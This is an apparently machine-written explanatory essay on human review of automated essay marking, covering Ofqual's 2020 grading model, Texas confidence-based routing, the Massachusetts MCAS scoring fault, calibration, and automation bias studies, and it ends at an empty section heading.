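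Both analyses give some support to dividing a task between the person and the machine. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or machine alone was 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) was too wide to show whether dividing the work helped. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with significantly better results, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Ghazali divides the work this way at Canberra Secondary, where Markly drafts the comments and he grades the finished essay.

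### Teachers who step in

When a class uses a tutoring program, the software chooses problems and gives hints, and the teacher helps students who need something else. With thirty students working on separate screens, the teacher has trouble telling which ones need that help.

Holstein and two colleagues built goggles that let a teacher look around the classroom and see information from the tutoring software floating above each student's head, according to The Hechinger Report. The teacher could tap a student's indicator to see more. The experiment involved 286 middle school students in 18 classrooms with eight teachers. Students learned more when their teachers had live information about learning and behaviour than in either of the other two conditions, one of which was an ordinary lesson with the software.

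*Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the gain as a tripling of what students learned in a short study. It reports one possible reason, which is that the goggles drew teachers toward students who had started with less knowledge and away from those most likely to ask for help, who are often more confident. This is good evidence for the second premise of the argument for a human check, that the reviewer needs information. Teachers in ordinary lessons could have gone to the same students but could not see which ones to go to.

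However, that study included only eight teachers, and Thomas and colleagues knew of no other study of its kind with teachers. Vincent Aleven worked on both papers, so their assessment is not independent. Thomas and colleagues studied three American middle schools where tutors joined students who were using maths software. Students with tutors did better on measures of proficiency and software use than students with the software alone. But schools did not randomly assign students. Tutors also had a live dashboard at only one site, so the results mostly concern the value of an extra person.

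More recent work suggests that teachers do not naturally spread their help among students. The finding comes from a 2026 conference paper by researchers at North Carolina State and Carnegie Mellon universities, announced in AlphaGalileo's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly When Using AI-Powered Tutoring*. The researchers hope dashboards could help teachers divide their time according to their own ideas of fairness and need. Carnegie Mellon also has a grant of nearly $2 million to develop and pilot a new version of the smart glasses by mid-2027, according to IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

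### Teachers who move students on

The goggles did not change the software's decisions, but teachers who use Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, an American algebra program, can overrule its decisions. The program estimates which skills a student has mastered and normally keeps the student on a section until they have mastered all of its skills. Teachers can move a student to a different section at any time, regardless of the estimate.

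*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examines two years of logs from 4,460 students in 18 high schools. Teachers overrode the program to end about 1% of sections in the first year and 2% in the second, although in Texas the share rose from 3% to 14%. The software itself moved students on without mastery far more often, in 13% of sections in the first year and 15% in the second, because it promotes anyone who runs out of problems.

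Some teachers seem to have overridden the system to move students who had fallen behind their classmates. In other cases, a teacher moved most of a class on the same day, or skipped almost everyone past a particular section. Overrides were also more common in the second half of the year, as state tests approached. Differences between schools explained 30% of the variation in overrides in the first year and 43% in the second, while differences between classrooms within a school explained only 7% and 6%. Overrides therefore often seem to reflect a school's schedule more than a teacher's judgement about an individual student.

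Students whose teachers had moved them on at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test than comparable classmates, with a margin of 0.06 either way. The program itself had raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations in the year it worked. Israni and colleagues compared students within the same classroom and adjusted for earlier test scores and background, but teachers may have moved students who were already struggling in ways the earlier test had missed. If such a hidden difference were as important as the earlier test score, the margin would widen to 0.14 and the estimate would be barely distinguishable from zero.

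Israni and colleagues also estimated that the effect of overrides varied between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the effects follow a bell curve, overrides helped in roughly one classroom in five. It would be useful to know what those teachers did differently. The program as a whole worked better in the second year, when teachers overrode it more and schools departed more often from its standard sequence, so its success can't have depended mainly on following the software strictly.

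Together with the evidence on the goggles, this suggests that a teacher's reason for overriding the software matters a lot. Teachers can use information about a particular student to spot something the software is handling badly. But they may also move a student on because the syllabus is crowded, even when the software correctly shows that the student hasn't learned the material.

### England's 2020 grades

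Teachers can also be wrong in the same direction at the same time. In March 2020, because of the coronavirus, the government in England cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which most universities use to decide whom to admit. Schools and colleges instead sent the exam boards the grade they judged each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students within each grade.

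The teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one student, but every year some students have a bad day, and teachers can't tell in advance which ones. A teacher correcting a machine's marks could be too optimistic in the same way without noticing.

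Ofqual relied on teachers' rankings of students but replaced the grades teachers had given with ones from a statistical model. It cited research showing that people are better at comparing students than at predicting what each will achieve. The model therefore overrode teachers, whereas usually a person overrides the system.

For a large class, the model started with the grades the school's students had achieved in that subject in recent years. It adjusted them if the 2020 students had stronger or weaker earlier results than those students, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. For A levels, the earlier results were GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. Ofqual gives the example of a school with 89 students over three years, of whom six got an A* and four were ungraded. If 30 students with a similar record of GCSE results took the subject in 2020, the school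 could expect about two A* grades and one ungraded result, before any later adjustments. A teacher who thought that five students deserved an A* and that everyone would pass could only use the ranking to determine which students got the two A* grades and which one was ungraded.

Small classes were different, because a handful of past results says little about the next handful of students. The model measured size by *n*, the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the entry in the historical data:

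1/*n* = ½ × (1/this year's entry + 1/historical entry).

Here *n* is the harmonic mean of the class size and the number of past students in the subject, so it is low if either number is low. When *n* was below 5, or the school had no history in the subject, the teachers' grades stood. When *n* was above 15, only the statistics determined how many of each grade the school received. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − *n*)/10. For example, a class of eight with 24 past students has an *n* of 12, so the teachers' grades count for 30%. If teachers put 80% of the class at B or above and the statistical prediction was 50%, the school would get 59%.

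Two students given the same grade by their teachers could therefore receive quite different final grades depending on how many others took the subject. On 2019 numbers, statistics alone would have set the distribution of grades for about four in five A level students. Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would gain. In a simulation that assumed fairly generous teachers, the share of A* grades was 12.8 percentage points too high in Classical Greek and 5.9 points too high in German. Ofqual considered offsetting this generosity by marking down larger classes, but decided that this would be unfair to the students in them.

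The model lowered about 39% of A level grades from what teachers had submitted. Ofqual instead emphasised that 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. Both figures can be true because most reductions were of a single grade. The 96.4% also counts any student who needed an A for a university place and was lowered from an A to a B.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, and in 51 of 55 A level subjects it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. For those tests, Ofqual left out schools with very few entries in the subject and assumed that the ranking of students was correct. It also measured accuracy across whole subjects, so the results did not show that the model was accurate for an unusually good student at a school that had never had an A*.

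A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records the decision on 17 August, days after A level students received their calculated grades, to award the teachers' grades. According to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student received the higher of the two grades. This reversed every reduction, justified or not, and kept every increase. National results were then at least as high as the teachers' grades implied, a level Ofqual had earlier called implausible.

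### Human input and human oversight

In 2020, schools and colleges submitted more than five million grades and rank positions, and experts compared several models before Ofqual chose one to calculate grades. This was *human input*, meaning judgement that goes into a decision before anyone has seen the result. Human oversight can begin only once there is a result to check, and nobody who knew the students checked their calculated grades before release. In the formula, both *h* and *f* were zero, so the share of wrong grades that students received was the same as the share the model produced.

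A teacher who writes the marking criteria for Ren, or marks the first few scripts for Markly to copy, is likewise providing input. That may well improve the drafts, but to correct a particular comment that comes out wrong, the teacher still has to read it.

If teachers had been allowed to review the 2020 grades, most would presumably have restored the ones they had originally submitted, including the optimistic ones. The catch rate would have been high, but so would the false override rate. Someone outside the school with evidence the model had not used, such as coursework or mock exams, would have been a better reviewer.

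Such a review could have started with the 3.6% of grades that differed from the teacher's by two grades or more. Based on 2019 entries, that is about 26,000 A level grades. At ten minutes each, checking them would have taken about 4,400 hours, or a week's work for 110 people. That seems manageable for a national exam system, even that summer, but the review would have missed every student who lost a university place because of a one-grade difference.

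## Calibration: fitting the system to the teacher, and deciding which outputs a person sees

Schools and exam boards that use automated marking usually have time to check some of the marks but not all. To choose which ones, they need to know how closely the system's marks follow a teacher's, how far to believe any confidence figure that comes with a mark, and how readily a reviewer should accept the result. People use the word *calibration* for work on all three:

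- Calibrating the marks means adjusting the system until its marks on a sample of work match the teacher's.
- Calibrating the confidence means making the system's stated confidence match how often it is right.
- Calibrating trust means bringing the reviewer's willingness to accept an output into line with its chance of being right.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A tool may match a teacher's marks 90% of the time and still report 99% confidence in every mark, and the teacher may accept all of its marks or none.

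### What a confidence figure should mean

A tool's confidence figures are calibrated if, among the marks given confidence *c*, a share *c* are right. In symbols, with *c* now standing for confidence and not for the catch rate,

P(right | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c*.

Of 800 marks given 95% confidence, for example, 760 should be right and 40 wrong. A tool is *overconfident* if fewer marks are right than its confidence figures imply. The table shows an invented tool that is overconfident by 10 percentage points at every confidence level.

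| Stated confidence | Marks | Wrong marks if calibrated | Wrong marks in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 120 |
| 80% | 150 | 30 | 45 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| All marks | 1,000 | 90 | 190 |

If teachers check every mark in which the system has less than 90% confidence, they check 200 marks and leave 800 unchecked. The school expects 40 errors among those 800, but there are 120.

The tool ranks its marks correctly, since the error rate rises as the confidence falls. A school that used only this ranking and had teachers check the 200 least certain marks would choose the same 200. Overconfidence causes harm when it leads the school to decide that checking 200 is enough. A calibrated tool can still be useless for choosing which marks to check. If this one gave every mark in the table 81% confidence, its figures would match the overall accuracy exactly (810 of the 1,000 marks are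 correct), but they would not show which marks were more likely to be wrong.

Averages can mislead about trust in the same way. If a tool gets 90 marks in 100 right and a teacher accepts 90, the acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy, but the teacher may have changed the wrong ten. A teacher who changed ten marks at random would on average correct one error and spoil nine right marks. Good screen design can discourage teachers from accepting too many marks, but teachers still need some sign of which marks are doubtful.

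### Marking a sample first

Teachers usually fit a marking tool to their own standards by marking some of the work themselves. Done carefully, this takes five steps:

1. The teacher marks a sample that includes strong, weak and unusual work.
2. The teacher or the developer gives the tool these scripts and marks, either as examples in its instructions or as training data.
3. The tool marks a fresh batch that the teacher has also marked, without access to the teacher's marks.
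4. The teacher compares the two sets of marks and looks for patterns, such as weak essays that come out too high.
5. If the differences are small enough, the tool marks the rest. If not, the teacher changes the instructions or marks more examples, and tests the tool on another fresh batch.

The fresh batch matters because a tool may reproduce the marks it was given and still do badly on new work. The three to five scripts that Ghazali marks for Markly cover only the first two steps, which is reasonable because he will read the comments anyway.

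Texas does something similar on a far larger scale for its state tests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state built its scoring engine from 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds. After the spring 2024 tests, the testing contractor refitted the engine to that year's answers. The contractor used about 2,500 to 8,100 essays per essay question and held back 15% to test the engine, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

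A weakness of this method is that the system also learns the teacher's inconsistencies. Suppose a teacher's mark for the same essay typically varies by about 4 points out of 100 from day to day. The average of four marked scripts will then typically be about 2 points too high or too low (4/√4), and a tool that copies this standard will apply that error to the whole class. With 100 marked scripts, the typical error falls to 0.4 points.

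More scripts do not help if the teacher is consistently biased. A tool fitted to a teacher who always gives long essays a few extra marks will do the same, and the comparison in the fourth step will still look excellent.

Even trained scorers often disagree. In Texas, two people gave the same score for an essay's ideas, on a scale from 0 to 3, only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the question. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires the scoring engine to agree with people as often as they agree with each other, which is a fair standard but not a high one for these essays. Teachers can measure their own consistency by marking 20 scripts again a few weeks later without looking at the first marks. A teacher who gives a quarter of the scripts a different mark the second time should not expect a tool to agree with them on nearly all.

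### How well current models mark essays

University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes the study of 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities, in which AI marks tended toward the middle. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the first two were the latest versions in April 2026. The researchers tried prompts ranging from a single sentence to the full marking criteria with the expected spread of marks, and used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model. They then tested those prompts on all 761 essays, including the 153, so the results may slightly overstate how well the models performed.

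British universities group marks into five bands, from a first down to a fail. The models put 63% of the Cambridge essays in the same band as the human examiners, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The university describes this as a match around half the time, roughly the average of the three percentages. But 456 of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan, so counting every essay equally gives about 44%.

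The researchers suspect that the result was better for Cambridge because its marks had the narrowest range, while Manchester Metropolitan's had the widest. The result may therefore be a poor measure of how well the models judged the Cambridge essays. If examiners gave 60% of a group's essays a 2:1, the second-highest band, a program that gave every essay a 2:1 would match them 60% of the time. Agreement rates are more informative when compared with this kind of guessing and with how often a second examiner agrees with the first.

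All three models shifted marks toward the middle. They marked essays worth 75 too low, and gave essays that examiners had marked at 50 several points too many on average. The models and the examiners agreed most often between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

A university could try to correct this by stretching the marks. Suppose that essays worth 75 receive 71 on average and essays worth 50 receive 54. Multiplying each mark's distance from 62.5 by about 1.5 would correct both averages, but it would also make individual errors about 50% larger. An essay that the model had marked 6 points too high compared with others of the same quality would end up about 9 points too high.

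The models also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Their marks were much closer to each other than to human marks, and each model gave the same or a similar mark when it graded an essay again. Agreement between two models, or between two runs of one model, is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right. The AI tool at NUS grades each English test twice, and if it behaves like these models, the second grade does little to confirm that the first is right.

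In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested the effect of style more directly. They wrote answers to 60 questions, a third of them essays and the rest maths and programming. They rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore style.

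| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Marks for maths and programming changed much less. This is a small preprint on two older models, and the researchers wrote all the answers themselves, so the deductions for real students could be quite different. Rewriting an argument as slang may also make it somewhat less precise, in which case part of the deduction would be fair.

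A 6 for a chatty essay looks plausible on its own, so this kind of error is easier to find before the tool is used. The teacher can rewrite a few sample essays in different styles and check whether the marks change.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

*Confidence-based routing* means sending people the outputs in which the system has least confidence and letting the others stand. Texas does this in its state tests. In spring 2024 the engine scored about 9.7 million written answers in the reading and language tests, and people scored 28% of them as well. They received answers for three reasons:

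| Reason for human scoring | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 16.4% |
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 2.3% |

The contractor fitted a separate statistical model to predict whether the engine's score would match the human one. The confidence figure is a percentile, so it gives an answer's rank, not the probability that its score is right. Answers below the 10th percentile go to people. The share in the table is higher than 10% because the contractor ran the engine before and after refitting it, and an answer went to a person if either version ranked it below the threshold.

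The human scorers do not see the engine's score, so they cannot simply agree with it, and their score becomes the final one. This differs from review, in which a person starts from the system's output.

The confidence figures identify answers that are harder to score. On short-answer questions, the engine's score matched the human score for 87.1% of answers in the random check but only 72.5% of low-confidence answers. Two human scorers also agreed with each other less often on the low-confidence answers, with agreement falling from 84.8% in the random check to 78.9%. The agency says that low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two scores.

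But most of the disagreements were probably among the answers that only the engine scored. At these average rates, people scoring 10,000 short answers would disagree with the engine on about 1,290. The low-confidence answers would contain about 450 of those disagreements, and the random check about 125 more. The other 700 or more would be in answers that no one would look at unless a school or parent asked for a rescore. Many of these would not be clear errors, since people disagreed with each other slightly more often than with the engine.

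The percentile cutoff also doesn't show how common errors are. Roughly a tenth of answers fall below it whether the engine gets 1% or 20% of its scores wrong, so the state needs the random check to estimate the error rate.

Neither the confidence figures nor the random check covers answers that the engine scores by simple rules. In spring 2024 about 10% of essays received an automatic zero, for example because they had fewer than nine words or consisted mainly of text copied from the passage. The engine does not send these to people. Most of the zeros are probably fair, but rules can miss answers that deserve credit. In 2026, according to The Texas Tribune, experts reviewed very short typed answers that had not fitted the original scoring rules, and about 27,200 students gained credit. (The automated engine had not scored any of those answers.)

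Texas has since added a rule based on the consequences of an error. In 2026 it automatically rescored essays for free when a student was one point short of the next performance level. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in Northside, a San Antonio district. The rule makes sense because confidence figures don't measure how much an error would matter to the student.

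The free rescoring also left districts with more money to pay for their own requests. One district told reporters it had submitted tests from students who were two points short. Dallas sent in more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% came back higher, according to KSAT. Districts presumably chose tests they expected to rise, so these figures are not error rates. Rescoring can also raise a correct mark by mistake, and since it cannot lower a mark, these mistakes do not cancel out. No one looks for students who passed by one point when they should have failed.

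### Confident errors

An invented example shows how much routing can achieve. A system marks 10,000 essays and gets 500 wrong. The school sends people the 2,500 essays whose marks the system is least certain about, and these contain 300 of the errors. People correct 70% of the 300, or 210. The remaining 290 errors are the 90 that people missed and the 200 in essays they never saw.

Routing helps here, because a random quarter of the essays would have contained only about 125 errors, and correcting 70% of those would have left more than 410. Routing also limits the number of correct marks that people wrongly change. If they wrongly change 2% of the correct marks they check, they add 44 errors, which brings the total to 334. If they checked all 10,000 essays at the same rates, they would miss 150 errors and add 190, leaving 340. In this example, checking the routed quarter leaves about as many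 errors as checking every essay.

Giving reviewers more time or training would not reduce the 200 confident errors, because reviewers never see them. These errors may also fall mostly on the same kinds of student. If a system confidently marks informal writing too low, routing will repeatedly miss students who write informally.

The school can estimate the number of confident errors only by checking some of the confident marks at random. If teachers independently marked 300 of the 7,500 unrouted essays, they would find about eight errors. That would suggest an error rate of about 2.7%, give or take 2 percentage points.

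### Why a random sample missed the Massachusetts fault

Massachusetts relies more on random checks. In grades 3 to 8, people rescore 10% of essays, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department (DESE). In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the software and one from a person. Essays that the software cannot score go to a person, but this rule would not apply to an essay that the software wrongly scores at zero.

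Of the 750,000 essays in 2025, then, people gave about 75,000 a second reading, or more if that total includes grade 10. If the sample was random and covered the period of the fault, it included about 140 of the 1,400 misscored essays.

But it was the Lowell teacher who found the problem, in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. After the state learned of it, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state fixed the fault in early August, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

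In its published comments, the department does not explain why the sample had not revealed the fault sooner. One plausible reason is that the people monitoring the scores looked mainly at overall agreement. The 140 essays would have been only 0.19% of the sample, and software and people often disagree anyway. In the Texas random check, scores from software and people for an essay's ideas, on a reported scale from 0 to 6, differed by more than one point on 7% to 13% of essays. If the figure in Massachusetts was 10%, an ordinary sample of 75,000 would contain about 7,500 such disagreements, and chance would typically move that number by about 80 either way. The fault would have added at most 140 more, which would be easy to overlook.

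People may also have finished most of the second readings before the fault began, since the department described it as temporary, or the sample may have missed the affected batches.

Lowell's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, suggested that checking 10% might not be enough. Doubling the sample would have included about 280 of the misscored essays, but also twice as many ordinary disagreements. Looking individually at the largest disagreements would probably have helped more, because few ordinary disagreements are likely to be as large as the six points on one of the Lowell essays. A list of essays that the software scored at zero and a person scored at five or more might have exposed the fault quickly. The other two Lowell essays would not have appeared on that list, because they were off by only one and two points.

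When a random sample does reveal a fault, the check itself corrects only the essays in the sample. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten affected students still depend on someone tracing the cause and rescoring the rest, as Cognia did. Random checks can also easily miss errors in a single class. If two marks in a class of 30 are wrong, a teacher who checks three scripts at random will miss both about 80% of the time.

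## Automation bias and what it is not

Routing and sampling determine only which outputs a person sees. A teacher who sees a wrong mark may still approve it, and people tend to call this *automation bias*. The term means accepting a wrong output, or missing a problem, because a machine gave a cue or failed to give one. A teacher can also approve a wrong mark for several other reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

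In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Suppose a maths program puts a warning next to the name of any student who seems stuck. One boy guesses his way through the exercises in a pattern the program does not detect. His teacher walks past a screen full of wrong answers because the boy's name has no warning.

In a *commission error*, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a marking tool proposes a zero for a history answer because it fails to detect the date. The date is in the second line, but the teacher approves the zero.

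### Other reasons for approving a wrong mark

Suppose a teacher would correctly give an essay 62 unaided, but gives it 58 after software suggests 54. The cause may be *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to any suggested value. A 54 pencilled in the margin by a colleague might have had the same effect. A researcher could separate anchoring from automation bias by telling some teachers that the 54 came from software and others that it came from a colleague. Only the additional shift toward 54 in the software group would count as automation bias.

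*Complacency* means checking a machine too little because it usually works, whether or not any errors result. A teacher who skims the software's drafts all afternoon is complacent even if every draft is right. If she instead reads a script closely but then talks herself into accepting the software's mark of 54, she isn't complacent, but she may well be showing automation bias.

Skimming can also be sensible. *Warranted reliance* means accepting outputs without a full check because the system is accurate enough that a full check isn't worth the effort. The teacher accepts that some wrong outputs will get through.

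Sometimes the teacher sees that 54 is too low but approves it anyway, because she has thirty scripts left before a deadline or fears having to justify the change. This is compliance, since she would say 62 if a colleague asked her privately. Warning her about automation bias would not help, but more time or a clear right to change marks might. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's outputs even when it is more accurate than they are, and so replace right marks with wrong ones.

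Suppose a teacher approves every output of a system that is right 999 times in 1,000. Her 100% approval rate, like the Eedi tutors' rate, does not show how carefully she read. An unbiased teacher would also have approved the 999 correct outputs, so only her response to the wrong one can show automation bias. Checking all 1,000 at two minutes each would take about 33 hours and find at most one error, so she may be right not to check low-stakes work.

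Even that is weak evidence. One miss may be bad luck, and at this error rate she would have to handle about 30,000 outputs to encounter 30 errors. She might also have missed the problem without the software. To establish that the software caused the miss, a researcher has to compare people who used it with people who faced the same problem without it.

### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same study. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all.

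Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and missing one of these was an omission error. For six others, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and following it was a commission error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

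Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) told readers that the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall:

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

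Automation bias can be strong even where the automation is worth having. With the aid, students got about 11 more events right where it worked and about 6 fewer right where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, its benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about 20 events in 100. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, which may be one reason the unaided students did so well on the 12 events where the aid failed.

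The students did not overestimate the aid, either. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still followed its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of the responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

A teacher has no gauge that is always right, so it is often harder to judge whether she should have rejected a mark than whether a student in the flight study should have ignored a false instruction. An experiment on Greek teachers who saw wrong AI marks is closer to school conditions. The flight study still gives unusually clear evidence of cause, because both groups faced identical events.

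Skitka's next study, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the screen and did multiplication problems. Across all the groups, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six, and pairs did not do detectably better than individuals.

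If one person misses 31% of unannounced events (1.85 out of six), two people watching independently should both miss only about 10% (0.6 out of six). The pairs missed far more than that. The study may have been too small to detect a slight benefit, and the co-pilots were busy doing sums. But a colleague who double-checks draft grades in a school is also likely to be busy, with her own marking, and if she sees the same draft, her check is not independent.

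### How attention comes into it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely by attention. People who have several things to do at once cannot watch all of them closely, so they take attention away from the task a machine seems to be handling. They look at the raw information less often, or look at it without taking it in. On this view the two overlap. Complacency is the reduced attention to the machine's task, and automation bias appears when the person goes along with a machine's mistake.

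This fits the flight experiments, where the joystick needed constant attention. It also suggests that a tutor supervising four chats will miss more bad drafts than a tutor supervising one. One of Skitka's results fits less well. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better, but their steering was not significantly better.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. Skitka's crew study supports this only in part. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors.

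More recent evidence suggests that a machine's advice can alter people's judgement even when nothing else competes for their attention. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra material such as an explanation. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

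All the groups were about equally accurate. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those with no help. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle made people better at it but did not prevent the shift. The experiment did not measure how often people caught the AI's mistakes, so it shows only that advice can change how people decide without changing how often they are right.

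### Sensitivity and willingness to intervene

Benk and Miller could separate these two things because they used signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements made on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to oversight, where the task is to detect wrong outputs.

Imagine that each draft mark gives the teacher some impression of being wrong, which can be weak or strong. Right marks give varying impressions around a low average, and wrong marks give varying impressions around a higher one. If both follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the teacher's *sensitivity*:

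*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*).

As before, *h* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is about 0.25 and *z*(2%) is about −2.05. A teacher who corrects 60% of wrong marks and spoils 2% of right ones has

*d′* ≈ 0.25 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.3.

A *d′* of zero would mean that she changes right marks as often as wrong ones.

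The teacher intervenes when her impression passes some threshold. The position of that threshold is the *criterion*, which describes her willingness to intervene:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

(Here *c* stands for the criterion, no longer for the catch rate or confidence.) Her criterion is about 0.9. A positive value means she needs fairly strong evidence before she changes a mark. If she lowered it to zero with the same sensitivity, she would catch about 88% of wrong marks but wrongly change about 12% of right ones.

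Automation bias could lower a teacher's sensitivity, because a plausible draft may make a wrong mark look right. It could also raise her criterion, so that she notices the same warning signs as before but wants more evidence before she contradicts the software. Urging teachers to challenge the software more often will lower their criterion, so they will catch more errors but also change more correct marks to wrong ones. To catch more errors without changing more correct marks, they have to get better at telling correct marks from wrong ones.

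### Why people miss rare errors

People can catch a smaller share of software's errors as the software improves and errors become rarer. The evidence comes mainly from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

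*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the person moves on, whereas older research on vigilance used signals that appeared only briefly. Marking is similar to screening in this respect, because a teacher can look at a script for as long as time allows. But judging whether an argument deserves a 6 or a 7 is not much like spotting a knife, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in schools.

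Part of the effect could be a reasonable change of criterion. Let *e* again be the share of outputs that are wrong. A teacher who wants as few errors as possible should change a mark only if her impression of it is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to come from a wrong mark as from a right one. That ratio is 1 when half the marks are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong, so she should demand much stronger evidence when errors are rare. The table shows what a teacher with a *d′* of 2.3 would do if she followed this rule.

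| Share of marks that are wrong | Right marks she spoils | Wrong marks she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 3% |

If 1% of the marks were wrong, her review would reduce that share slightly, to about 0.9%. A teacher who still caught 60% of the wrong marks and spoiled 2% of the correct ones would raise it to 2.4%. So if all errors matter equally, 20% can be the best catch rate for a careful teacher to aim for.

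Leaving a wrong mark in place and wrongly changing a correct one often do different amounts of harm. If the first does about 12 times as much harm as the second, the teacher should keep her old threshold at 1% and accept the extra wrongly changed marks. This could be the case for a wrongly failed exam if the student can easily appeal against the teacher's change but would never learn of the software's mistake.

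However, people probably do not miss rare targets only because they have weighed the odds. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. A teacher whose mind has wandered is hardly judging the script at all, rather than applying a stricter standard to it. Other researchers have suggested that people searching for rare targets give up too soon, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this for displays that change as people watch.

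Whatever the cause, the effect has proved hard to remove. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, and his colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. False alarms rose as well, as one would expect if the bursts had mainly made people more willing to report a target.

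A school should therefore be careful with catch rates from a trial where many outputs were wrong. If teachers catch 80% of errors when half the marks they check are wrong, they may catch a much smaller share when only one in a hundred is.

### When people reject the machine

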